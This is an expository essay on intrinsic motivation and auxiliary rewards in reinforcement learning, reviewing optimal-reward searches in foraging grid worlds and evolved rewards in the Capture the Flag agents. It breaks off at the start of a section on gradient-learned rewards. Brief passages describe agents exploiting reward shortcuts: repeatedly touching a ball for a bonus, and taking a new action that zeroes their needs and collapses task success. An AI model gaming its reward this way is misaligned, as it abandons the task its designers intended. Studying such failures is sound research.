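# Intrinsic motivation and auxiliary rewards in reinforcement learning: do they show that several drives beat one?

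## The claim, and what counts as a mixed objective

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves at a task by trial and error, using a numerical reward that follows its actions. The reward normally reflects the task, such as points in a video game or the distance a simulated robot has walked. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also tried rewards with no direct connection to the task, such as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places. They call this intrinsic motivation, a term from psychology. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the term to a 1950 study by Harlow, in which rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no food or other reward.

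Agents that receive such extra rewards, or that practise side problems along with the main one, often learn better than agents with the task reward alone. Few people doubt that this is useful engineering. The dispute is over whether these results show that, in general, an optimization process that selects agents for success at one thing tends to favour agents that pursue several.

### Agents, rewards and values

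At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent chooses actions according to a rule called its policy. It learns to maximize the return, the sum of future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less: Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The value function gives the return the agent can expect if it starts in a given state and follows its policy.

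*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates these terms with a column of five cells. The agent moves up or down, and the episode ends when it enters the top or bottom cell. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is always to go down, and under it the three middle cells have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, from top to bottom. With γ = 0, only the cell just above the bottom one has any value, because the agent ignores everything beyond its next step. With γ = 1, the agent in the centre has no reason to prefer down to up, since it can turn round later and collect the same reward.

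The agent has to learn these values. A common method, temporal-difference learning, corrects the value of a state s after each step by the rule V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)], where s′ is the next state and η sets the size of the correction. Suppose every value starts at 0 and η = 0.5. Until the agent receives a reward, the term in brackets is 0 and the values don't change. When the agent first reaches the goal, the value of the last middle cell rises to 0.5. On the next pass, the value of the cell above it rises to 0.225, which is half of 0.9 × 0.5. The effect of the reward spreads backwards one cell per pass.

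### Sparse and shifting rewards

A column of five cells is short enough for an agent to reach the goal by chance. Many tasks have a sparse reward, one that is zero for almost every state and action, and finding it by chance can take a very long time. *Deep Sea*, a test problem in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), is a clear example. The agent crosses a grid of N by N cells and earns the main reward only if it goes right at every one of N steps. An agent that picks its direction at random needs about 2ᴺ episodes to do so, which is roughly a thousand when N is 10 and a million when N is 20. Until then, temporal-difference learning cannot pass that reward back to earlier states.

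The standard example among real games is *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player moves between rooms and scores only by finding objects or reaching an exit. In *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) judge such games almost impossible for agents that explore by randomly varying their actions. A designer can add small rewards along the way, but they point out that this often requires knowledge the agent lacks. For example, rewarding each step towards the exit of a maze requires already knowing the shortest path. Much of the appeal of a novelty bonus is that it doesn't require such knowledge.

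Shifting rewards cause a different problem for agents that store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, as Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) describe in *Space-sampled Value Decay*. After the environment changes, the stored experience is out of date, and so are the values the agent learned from it. The agent never corrects the old value of a place it no longer visits. The paper's remedy pulls the values of randomly chosen states back towards a neutral baseline. It improved on the underlying algorithm in all six changing environments tested, including a landing game in which the favoured pad switches. Because the remedy works by forgetting and adds no reward term, a changing environment is not in itself an argument for extra drives.

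### Objective, reward and drive

"The agent's goal" can mean at least three things, and confusing them leads to bad arguments about intrinsic reward. The evaluation objective is the final measure of success, such as game score for a designer or number of offspring for natural selection. The training reward is the number the agent receives at each step and learns to maximize. A drive is something the trained agent keeps pursuing for its own sake, whatever signal trained it.

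The evaluation objective and the training reward can differ by design. In the "optimal reward problem", described in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), an agent learns from an intrinsic reward, and the designer judges that reward by how much task reward the agent collects over its lifetime. The two can also differ by accident, because a designer writes a reward function with only certain situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes treating the written function only as evidence of what the designer wants.

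The best-known gap of this sort comes from biology. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) observe in *Scalar reward is not enough* that evolution optimizes only for reproductive fitness, yet the animals it produces seek food, water, company and sex, and need not represent reproduction as a goal. Barto takes up the same puzzle from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who asked why people care about anything other than successful descendants. There is little doubt that organisms have many drives under a single evaluation objective, but it is harder to say whether this is because several drives beat one or because evolution had only crude materials to work with.

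The step that experiments most often leave out is the one from training reward to drive. An engineer who adds a novelty bonus knows what the training reward contains, but that doesn't show what the trained agent pursues. In many applications, the policy stays fixed after training and the agent receives no further reward. It may still explore unfamiliar rooms, or it may go straight for the points.

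Barto describes how psychologists dealt with a similar problem in animals. One theory held that animals explore only because exploring has led to food in the past. A reward learned that way loses its effect unless it is occasionally paired with food again. The chance to explore kept its effect without this pairing, and young children explore before they have had time to learn that it brings rewards. Researchers could test an artificial agent in the same way by removing the link between exploring and scoring and seeing whether the agent keeps exploring.

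### Three things called a mixed objective

The simplest mixed objective is a sum of reward terms. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula, r = λr_int + (1 − λ)r_ext, where r_int is the intrinsic reward, r_ext is the task reward and λ sets their balance. The terms need not be intrinsic. For example, a standard walking task for simulated robots rewards staying upright and moving forward, and penalizes effort.

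Adding a reward term can change which behaviour is best, but it doesn't always. Murphy describes a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it over and over and neglect the match. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if the bonus for a move from s to s′ has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any fixed score for states. With such a bonus, what the agent gains by approaching the ball it loses on leaving, so an agent with two reward terms has the same optimal behaviour as an agent with one. Most novelty bonuses do not have this form, so they can pull the agent away from the task.

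Auxiliary tasks work differently, by shaping how the agent represents its input. Modern agents use neural networks whose early layers turn raw input, such as pixels, into an internal representation. A designer can attach extra outputs to those layers and train them on side problems, so that errors on those problems also shape the representation. *Work in Progress* (2020), a paper on auxiliary tasks, defines them as tasks whose outputs only supply gradients, the signals that adjust the network. The designer could remove those outputs after training without changing how the agent acts. When rewards are sparse, auxiliary tasks give the network something to learn from during the long stretches without reward, although *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that no theory guarantees a benefit for the main task.

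The boundary is less clear than the definition suggests. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), each side problem is a control problem with its own reward and policy, and these policies share layers with the one for the main task. Störck and colleagues implement their forgetting rule as an auxiliary loss (an extra error term that the network learns to reduce), but it alters behaviour directly. When they set its baseline high, unvisited states look attractive and the agent explores them, even though its reward has no novelty term.

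The remaining kind of mixture divides the agent into modules. A monolithic agent learns one value function for all its needs, while a modular agent learns one for each need and combines them to choose an action. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* compares the two designs on the task of keeping a set of bodily variables in balance. Suppose that an agent can reach food worth 1 on the left or water worth 1 on the right, but not both. A monolithic agent correctly values its position at 1. If each of two modules estimates value as if it controlled the next move, each estimate is 1 and their sum is 2. The modular agent therefore has different value estimates, and may behave differently, even when the needs and their weights are the same.

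### Why counting terms settles nothing

This example covers three steps of an agent whose designer weights the task reward at 0.8 and a novelty bonus at 0.2.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Novelty bonus | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Weighted sum | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.938 |

The learner receives only the bottom row. Its return, 0.938, equals 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 1.45, so adding the weighted terms at each step gives the same total as adding the two weighted returns at the end. A designer who got the numbers 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8 from a single source would have trained the same agent. *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) combines a list of rewards into one number in the same way, using fixed weights that add up to 1. One can also split any single reward into parts. The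 score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, is already a sum of points for different objects.

The bonus in the novelty row depends on the agent's history. A place is new only once, so the bonus shrinks as the agent learns, while the task reward for a given event stays the same. The sum is still one number per step, but the behaviour that maximizes it keeps changing.

Some combinations of aims can't be captured by a fixed weighted sum. For example, a taxi might have a fast route that scores 10 for time and 0 for energy, an economical route that scores 0 and 10, and a middle route that scores 4 on both. With equal weights, the routes score 5, 5 and 4. Any other weights raise one of the extreme routes above 5 and leave the middle one at 4, so it never wins. Yet a rider who judges each trip by the worse of its two scores would always choose the middle route. (A rider who cares only about average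 scores over many trips would do better by alternating the extremes.) Vamplew and colleagues base part of their case for separate rewards on such trade-offs. They also argue that pain and hunger could not share a single signal, because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. That goes too far, since a single reward that depends on the state of the body can weigh pain heavily now and hunger heavily later.

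Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when one reward suffices. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories. A single reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- they rank every pair of options, if only as equal;
- they contain no cycles;
- mixing two options with the same third one never reverses their order;
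- between a better and a worse option there is always a break-even gamble;
- putting the same experience in front of two histories scales the difference between them by a fixed factor, which serves as the discount.

A goal such as "go as fast as possible while keeping average energy use under a limit" can break the conditions on mixing and on break-even gambles. Goals that a person cannot compare at all break the condition on ranking. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also stresses this restriction.

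A novelty bonus is usually added to the reward as a weighted term, so an agent with one is still an example of single-reward learning. But an agent trained on a single reward can have several drives. For example, an agent that maximizes food plus novelty may seek novelty even where it brings no food. The important distinction is between an agent that pursues only the evaluation objective, seeking other things just as a means to it, and an agent that keeps pursuing those things after they stop serving that objective.

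### The claim and its rival

The claim is that when rewards are sparse or shifting, agents that pursue exploration, control or bodily balance for their own sake score higher on the evaluation objective than agents that pursue only that objective. On this view, optimization pressure, whether from natural selection or from a developer's search, should therefore tend to produce agents with several drives.

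Proponents of the rival view accept the experimental results but attribute them to the learner's weakness. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) states that every practical agent is limited in computation, representation and data, and that a well-chosen intrinsic reward helps offset those limits. On this view, an added reward is a designer's aid, and a learner with more memory, foresight or experience would need less of it. The two sides therefore disagree about whether agents will need added rewards less as they improve, and about whether a reward that helped in training leaves a lasting drive behind.

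The evidence comes from several lines of work. In small simulated foraging worlds, researchers searched through many possible rewards for the one whose learners scored highest on fitness. Later studies let larger agents learn or evolve their rewards. Experiments on Atari games add curiosity bonuses where points are rare. Other work trains agents on auxiliary prediction and control tasks. Empowerment studies reward agents for how much their actions can influence what they observe next, without reference to any task. Homeostatic agents, which *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses to study eating, earn reward by keeping internal variables within a narrow range. Recent experiments apply curiosity bonuses to language models. Meta-reinforcement learning studies train agents with memory across many tasks, using only the task reward, to test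 whether they learn to explore without a bonus for it.

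## Searching for the best reward in small foraging worlds

Researchers usually test an intrinsic reward by inventing a bonus and checking whether agents learn better with it. Around 2010, a group at the University of Michigan and the University of Massachusetts instead fixed a measure of fitness, had a computer try each of thousands of possible reward functions, and kept the one whose learners ended up fittest. Of all the work on intrinsic reward, this comes closest to how natural selection shapes what animals find rewarding.

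### The optimal reward framework

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set out the idea, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed it further. The framework needs an agent A that learns, a set R of reward functions it could have, a probability distribution P over environments, and a fitness function F, which assigns a number to the agent's whole life history h. The optimal reward function is

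r* = arg max (r ∈ R) 𝔼[F(h)], where M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩.

The optimal reward r is the one with the highest average score over many trials. In each trial, an environment M is drawn, the agent acts and learns there with reward r, and the resulting history is scored.

There are two searches, one inside the other. During its life, the agent learns to maximize r and never sees F. The outer search compares whole lives by F and changes only r. The two searches also pick up different facts. If food always comes in boxes but the boxes are in different places in each environment, the outer search can find a reward that makes agents interested in boxes, while each agent has to learn where its own boxes are.

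Singh and colleagues require the set R to include a fitness-based reward, one given exactly when fitness increases. If fitness is measured by offspring, for example, this reward could be 1 for each birth and 0 otherwise. The optimal reward therefore can never do worse in expected fitness than the fitness-based one, as Singh and colleagues point out. *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral thesis from the same group (Sorg, 2011), gives this as a guarantee. So it is very weak evidence that some other reward won, and with thousands of candidates, it would be surprising if the fitness-based reward came out exactly on top. The informative results are the size of the gap and what the winning reward is given for.

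### Paying for water and for opening boxes

In the simplest example, from the 2009 paper, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The group tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value to every combination of hunger and thirst.

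The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but those agents ate too little.

An agent with the fitness-based reward could also have learned to drink, since temporal-difference learning passes the value of a meal back to the drink that made it possible. Rewarding the agent directly for water saves the time it would need to learn this connection.

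The boxes experiment goes further, because the best reward encourages something that looks like play. The grid is again 6×6, and barriers divide it into four rooms. Two of the four corners contain boxes, which gives six possible layouts, and each agent keeps the same layout for life. Besides moving, the agent can open a box or eat. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat then because the food escapes once the box is fully open. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds one to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step.

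The agent uses Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates a value for each action in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. The candidate rewards depended only on the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes, not on its location. Hunger and box states have seven possible combinations, and the group tried 54,000 ways of assigning them values between −1 and 1. To compare the candidates fairly, they scored each one at the best of several settings for the learning rate and the amount of random action.

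They ran the search under two conditions. In one, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always had food. In the other, agents lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food anywhere for the first 10,000. These were the winning rewards, next to the best fitness-based ones:

| State of the agent and the boxes | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: best fitness-based | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: best fitness-based |
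|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

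When food is available throughout, the best reward function gives 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box, before the agent has eaten anything. In the other condition, the reward for a half-open box is −0.01, which is 0.04 higher than for any other state in which the agent is hungry. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so this difference encourages the agent to open boxes even though the reward is negative.

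Each meal adds one to fitness, but the winning rewards also give the agent more for a meal when the other box is open. This favours running back and forth between the boxes, which was the better strategy in most layouts. The group chose the closing probability so that an open box would take ten steps on average to close, longer than the average walk between boxes. Agents with the winning reward learned to run between the boxes, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close.

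When food came only in the second half, agents with the winning reward spent the first half opening empty boxes. As soon as food appeared, they ate at a nearly constant rate. Agents with the fitness-based reward ate slowly at first and then faster, because they still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

This condition comes unusually close to showing a drive rather than just a reward term. An agent that opens boxes for 10,000 steps before food exists in its world cannot have learned to open them to get food. Psychologists used much the same reasoning about exploration in young children.

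But the design favoured play. Agents could gain no fitness in the first half and opening boxes carried no danger, so they lost nothing by practising. Food then appeared in the boxes at step 10,000 of every life that the search scored, so the practice was reliably useful later. The best reward also included a reward for opening boxes in the condition with food throughout, which is a harder test because agents could have spent that time eating.

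### Why a penalty for hunger helps

Part of the advantage in these experiments does not come from extra drives. The best fitness-based rewards in the table give a hungry agent −0.005 or −0.01 rather than 0. Singh and colleagues also tested "simple" fitness-based rewards, which give a hungry agent 0, and the best overall reward beat these by a large margin. Allowing a small penalty for hunger closed part of that gap.

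The reason is that the agent starts by estimating the value of every action at roughly 0. Suppose that hunger gives a reward of −0.01, the learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99. After the agent tries an action and stays hungry, its estimate for that action becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.01 + 0.99 × 0) = −0.001. The actions it hasn't tried are still at 0 and now look better, so it tries one of those next time. This goes on until it has tried everything many times or found food. Staying hungry forever is worth −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, so a starting value of 0 is far too optimistic, and this makes the agent explore. If hunger gives 0, an unsuccessful action leaves that action's estimate about where it was, and the agent has no reason to switch.

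As Sorg notes, adding a constant c to every reward shifts every value by c/(1 − γ). This doesn't change the ranking of policies. The agents with and without the hunger penalty therefore both pursue food, and the one with the penalty explores better only because its initial value estimates are high. A designer could get the same effect by leaving hunger at 0 and starting every estimate at 1.

A fair test of whether several drives beat one should compare the mixed reward with the best fitness-based reward. Comparing it with the most naive version of the task reward would count good exploration as a benefit of the mixture, even though a better starting point would have supplied some of it. The winning reward still beat the best fitness-based reward in both conditions.

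Optimistic starting values wear off, though. So do the bonuses that Ng and colleagues proved leave the best policy unchanged, since Wiewiora showed in 2003 that adding one is equivalent to changing the agent's starting values. Singh and colleagues argue that such help would be of little use to an agent whose food arrives after 10,000 steps, unless it lasted long enough to keep the agent opening boxes until then. A permanent reward for opening boxes avoids this problem.

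### When the best reward drops an aim

Sorg describes a case in which a limited learner needs fewer things to pursue. In his Fish-or-Bait world, another 6×6 grid, the designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Worms are easy to get because the agent can stand at the worm supply and eat. To catch a fish, it has to pick up a worm, carry it past some barriers without eating it, and eat at the pond. Learning to do this takes about 12,000 steps.

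Sorg searched for the best reward separately for lives of 1,000 to 50,000 steps. He compared it with the designer's own values, and allowed these the best possible constant shift, so optimistic starting values cannot explain the difference. What the best reward paid for depended on how long the agent had to live:

- Up to about 12,000 steps, it paid a little for worms and nothing for fish.
- From there to 25,000 steps, it paid well for worms and punished eating fish. The agent had time to learn to fish but not enough time left to profit from it.
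- From 26,000 steps on, it paid for fish and punished eating worms, so that the agent wouldn't eat its bait.

Even after the best shift, the agent with the designer's values started fishing only when lifetimes reached 40,000 steps. In the long lifetimes, the agent with the best reward earned about 450 more units of the designer's return.

The designer in this world has two aims, and for most lifespans the best reward function rewards one and penalizes the other. Both this result and the boxes experiment show that the best reward for a limited learner can differ from the evaluation objective, but they differ on whether it should contain more aims or fewer. Rewarding a step on the way to food helped in the boxes world, while removing a distraction helped in Fish-or-Bait. If outer searches have a general tendency, it is to fit the reward to the learner and its circumstances. *BAMDP Shaping*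 (2024) similarly interprets the original work as showing that the optimal reward depends on regularities across the environments and on properties of the agent.

### Food that the agent cannot see

The second experiment by Singh and colleagues uses a reward that depends on the agent's own history, whereas the reward in the boxes experiment depended on things in the outside world. The world is a 3×3 grid with three dead-end corridors, and a worm sits at the end of one of them. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can see a worm only when standing on the same square.

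This agent plans by counting what has followed each action, building a model of the world from these counts, and always taking the action that looks best in the model. But the model uses only what the agent currently observes, so it has no record of which corridors the agent has checked since its last meal.

The candidate rewards were weighted sums of two terms. One is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The other is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this place. Repeating an action in the same place after one step earns 0, after two steps 0.5, and after ten steps 0.9. The bonus therefore recovers after every visit, unlike a novelty bonus that shrinks permanently.

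The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the recency term. With these weights, repeating an action after ten steps gives a reward of about 0.89, six times what the food term adds for a meal. Over lives of 10,000 steps, agents with this reward ate 408.7 worms on average. Agents with the fitness-based reward ate 1.1, and agents that moved at random ate 60.5.

The first comparison, a factor of more than 370, mostly shows how badly the planner fails when food is its only reward. After finding a worm in one place, it predicts that food will be there again, so it gets stuck, stops searching, and does worse than random movement. The advantage over random movement, a factor of nearly seven, is a more reasonable measure of what systematic exploration adds. Neither comparison shows whether the agent needed a second reward term or just a better memory.

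### What a better agent would gain

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They varied the agent's abilities as well as its reward, and searched for the best reward for each kind of agent.

They began with the worm world but let the agent see the worm, and they varied how many steps ahead it could plan. In this small grid, the agent never needs to look more than eight steps ahead to find food. An agent that looks only three steps ahead often sees no food, so all its options look equally good and it picks one at random. A recency bonus gives it a better basis for choosing by favoring places it hasn't visited lately.

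The benefit of the best internal reward depended strongly on planning depth. At depth 0 the agent does no planning, so its reward has no influence on what it does. At depth 8 or more it can always plan all the way to the food, and the task reward alone is optimal. The benefit was greatest at depths in between. In some cases, an agent with the best internal reward did as well as one that used the task reward and planned two steps further ahead.

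Next they hid the worm again and added an agent that keeps track of which corridors it has checked since its last meal. They call this agent unbounded. It receives only the task reward. The results are averages over runs of 200,000 steps:

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Limited planner, task reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Limited planner, best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
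| Unbounded agent, task reward | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

With only the task reward, the limited planner eats no more than a worm or two however long it lives. With the right internal reward, it earns about 65 percent of the unbounded agent's return. But the agent that can remember where it has looked earns the full return without any bonus. This is the clearest support in these experiments for the view that added rewards compensate for weaknesses in the learner. The recency bonus is a crude substitute for memory. It sends the agent to places it hasn't visited lately, which are often but not always places where the worm could be.

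The group's next example uses a similar world with a dark room in the middle. The room covers two squares, and inside it the agent can't tell which square it is on. With the task reward alone, the agent keeps entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights for eating, for trying rarely used actions, and for being in situations that the agent's model predicts badly, and found 0.267, 0.047 and −0.963. The large negative weight keeps the agent out of the dark room, and its return rises from 0.0138 to 0.0895 per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best route around the room.

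A common kind of curiosity bonus rewards agents for situations they predict badly, but this agent did best with a heavy penalty for them. Its model could never predict the dark room accurately, so it gained nothing by going back. The example counts against the simple idea that selection favours curiosity as such.

The same reward did well in a second world, where a large fan blows the agent away from the food. An agent using it earned 0.0782 per step there, compared with 0.0806 for the reward the search found for that world and 0.0335 for the task reward. The group also tested one standard task they hadn't built, in which the agent swings a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. Rewarding the height of the tip helped at every level of detail in the agent's value estimates except the coarsest.

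Sorg and colleagues therefore conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from an internal reward that differs from the designer's. As stated, this is close to a truism, because by "unbounded" they mean that the designer can choose from every possible way of turning past experience into action. An agent with the designer's reward can already use whichever of these best serves the designer's purposes, so no other reward can do better. Such an agent would still explore whenever what it learned was likely to increase its reward later.

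The economists Samuelson and Swinkels reached a similar view about evolution. In a passage quoted by Singh and colleagues, they argue that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by caring only about its number of descendants, but that without that understanding "there is evolutionary value in placing utility on intermediate actions". Sorg borrows their example that many people stay afraid of a snake even after someone tells them it is harmless. On this account, people evolved to fear snakes in general because someone who misjudges a dangerous one may not live to learn from the mistake.

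The evidence is mixed on what happens as agents improve without becoming perfect. In the planning experiment, the internal reward stopped helping once the agent could plan far enough ahead. But as planning depth first increased from 0, the internal reward became more useful, because an agent needs some ability to act on a reward before a good one can help it. And depth 8 is enough only because the grid has nine squares. An agent that plans much further ahead in a much larger world may be no closer to the point where the task reward is enough. The experiments give good support to the rival view's explanation of why added rewards help, but they don't establish that agents will stop needing them as they improve.

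The scores also leave out the computation used by the outer search. If each of the 54,000 rewards in the boxes experiment was tested in 200 environments for 10,000 steps each, the search used 108 billion steps to improve a single life of 10,000. More recent grid searches are larger still. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) scores 312,130 reward functions for a food-seeking agent, with 300 lives for each. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, call the earlier results "weak mitigation" of limited computing resources, since they establish only that better rewards exist. This is less of an objection for natural selection, because earlier generations have already done the search. A developer could use the same amount of computation for longer training or a better planner.

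### Outside the conditions of the search

The guarantee that the best reward never loses holds only for expected fitness, and only in the environments that the search covers. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested what happens outside those environments, using a neural-network learner in small grid tasks with keys and doors. Each candidate reward added four needs to the task reward, one each for seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping an object, and opening or closing a door or box. The search set how much each need counted, how far one event reduced it and how fast it grew back.

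Metoyer used two search methods, an evolutionary algorithm and random sampling, with 120 candidates each. The reward found by the evolutionary search gave positive weight to all four needs. On a task not used in the search, agents with this reward averaged a success rate of 0.46 over training, compared with 0.004 for the task reward alone and 0.06 for the task reward with a novelty bonus. A hand-designed reward that singled out the right key and the locked door reached 0.77. So a searched mixture can also help outside tiny worlds with hand-picked features, though a reward based on detailed knowledge of the task did better.

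The search scores were less reliable. All three finalists from the evolutionary algorithm did worse in new runs, with the top one falling from 0.71 to 0.59. All three from random sampling did better and ended up ahead. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the evolutionary search had partly selected for luck because it scored each candidate on only three runs per task.

Finally, Metoyer gave the agents a new action that set all four needs to zero without penalty. An agent that took it immediately received the entire reward for satisfying them. Three of the needs never grew back, so picking up the key or opening the door then brought no extra reward, and the agent lost the guidance that had made the reward useful. On one of the tasks used in the search, average success fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the 0.29 that agents with only the task reward had reached in separate runs. The action had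 not existed during the search, so no candidate had lost fitness for being vulnerable to it.

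## Learned and evolved rewards in larger agents

In the foraging worlds, researchers could try thousands of rewards one by one because each simulated life took little computation. That is impractical for an agent that learns from pixels over billions of steps, so later researchers automated the search for rewards. Some evolved the reward, and others used gradients to adjust it in small steps that raised the task score. These methods can search far larger sets of rewards. But people still decide what the search can change, and if it cannot remove a reward term, its results cannot show that agents are better off with that term.

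### Rewards as evolved programs

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the 6×6 world of food and water. He used genetic programming, which produces new computer programs by altering and recombining the ones that score best. Each program calculated the agent's reward from a few variables. Niekum fixed those variables and the measure of fitness, but the programs could compute almost any function of the variables.

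With hunger and thirst as its only inputs, the evolved reward beat both the fitness-based reward and the best reward from the earlier exhaustive search, which had tried only a coarse set of values. Adding the agent's position as an input improved the result slightly. Niekum also added up to four variables containing random numbers, and evolution slowed only a little. The foraging result therefore also holds when the search is automated. But the agent and its world were still tiny, and the only need besides food was water, without which the agent could not eat.

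### Capture the Flag

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran a much larger test. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two players each try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. Players can tag opponents to send them back to their starting point. The team with more captures after five minutes wins, and the map changes from game to game.

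Agents were evaluated on their probability of winning. Winning is a very sparse reward, because an agent makes 4,500 decisions in a game and learns the result only at the end. Each agent therefore also had an internal reward for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, being tagged, or seeing a teammate score, and evolution determined how much each kind counted.

A population of 30 agents played thousands of games in parallel, and each agent learned to maximize its own internal reward. From time to time, the system compared one agent's estimated chance of winning with another's. If the first agent was clearly weaker, it copied the other's network, event weights and learning settings. Each copied event weight then had a 5 percent chance of rising or falling by 20 percent. The agent then played at least 1,000 games before the next change.

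The designers chose the 13 events and decided whether each one counted as good or bad. Agents began with weights of random size, between 0.1 and 10, and evolution could change only the size, by 20 percent at a time. Such changes cannot turn a reward into a penalty or reduce a weight to exactly zero, and even ten cuts in a row would leave about a tenth of it. Every agent therefore had 13 reward terms throughout, and evolution could not select an agent rewarded only for winning.

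In *Capture the Flag*, the agents' Elo rating, a measure of skill based on match results, rose to nearly 1600, above that of strong human players (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019). Even when the agents had a reaction delay of 267 milliseconds, strong human players won only 21 percent of games against them. Agents that trained against copies of themselves and received a reward only for the result stayed near 500, the rating of an agent that acts at random. Agents that trained in the same way with the game's standard points as rewards did much better but peaked below strong humans.

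To see what the evolved weights added, one needs two agents that differ only in their rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues report such a pair in a test called fetch, which is capture the flag without opponents. None of the agents in this table had trained on it:

| Agent | Reward | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Standard game points | 9 |
| Population | Standard game points | 14 |
| Population | Evolved weights | 23 |
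| Population, with a network that works at two speeds | Evolved weights | 37 |

Replacing the standard points with evolved weights raised the score from 14 to 23. Changing the network raised it further, to 37, so the evolved reward accounted for only part of the agents' success.

Even the first of these gains has more than one possible explanation. The standard points cover only six of the 13 events and give nothing, for example, when an opponent captures the flag. The evolved rewards covered all 13, so the agents may have benefited from the extra events rather than from the evolution of the weights. Training a population with fixed weights on all 13 events would have distinguished these explanations. Both agents in this comparison also had several reward terms. The only agents with a single term were rewarded just for winning and trained without a population. Their failure is good evidence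 that a win signal is too sparse for this learner, but little evidence about a learner that can work out which of its 4,500 decisions mattered.

The reward weights also changed during training. Early on, agents gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. Defending the home base became common again at about the same time. This resembles Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, where the best reward also depended on how much the agent had time to learn. Rewarding flag pickups is useful for an agent that can do little else. But losing agents copied a winner's network together with its reward weights, so some reward weights may have spread simply because they belonged to a skilled agent.

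The agents' goals all came from the designers' list and all bear on who wins, although Jaderberg and colleagues describe the internal reward as allowing agents to generate their own goals. One could test whether tagging had become a drive by putting trained agents in a game where tagging opponents makes the tagger's team lose, and seeing whether they keep tagging.

### Learning a reward by gradient

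Evolving a reward function requires training many agents to find out which rewards work. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* describes a way to improve the reward while a single agent is learning. The technique applies to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to make actions followed by high returns more likely.

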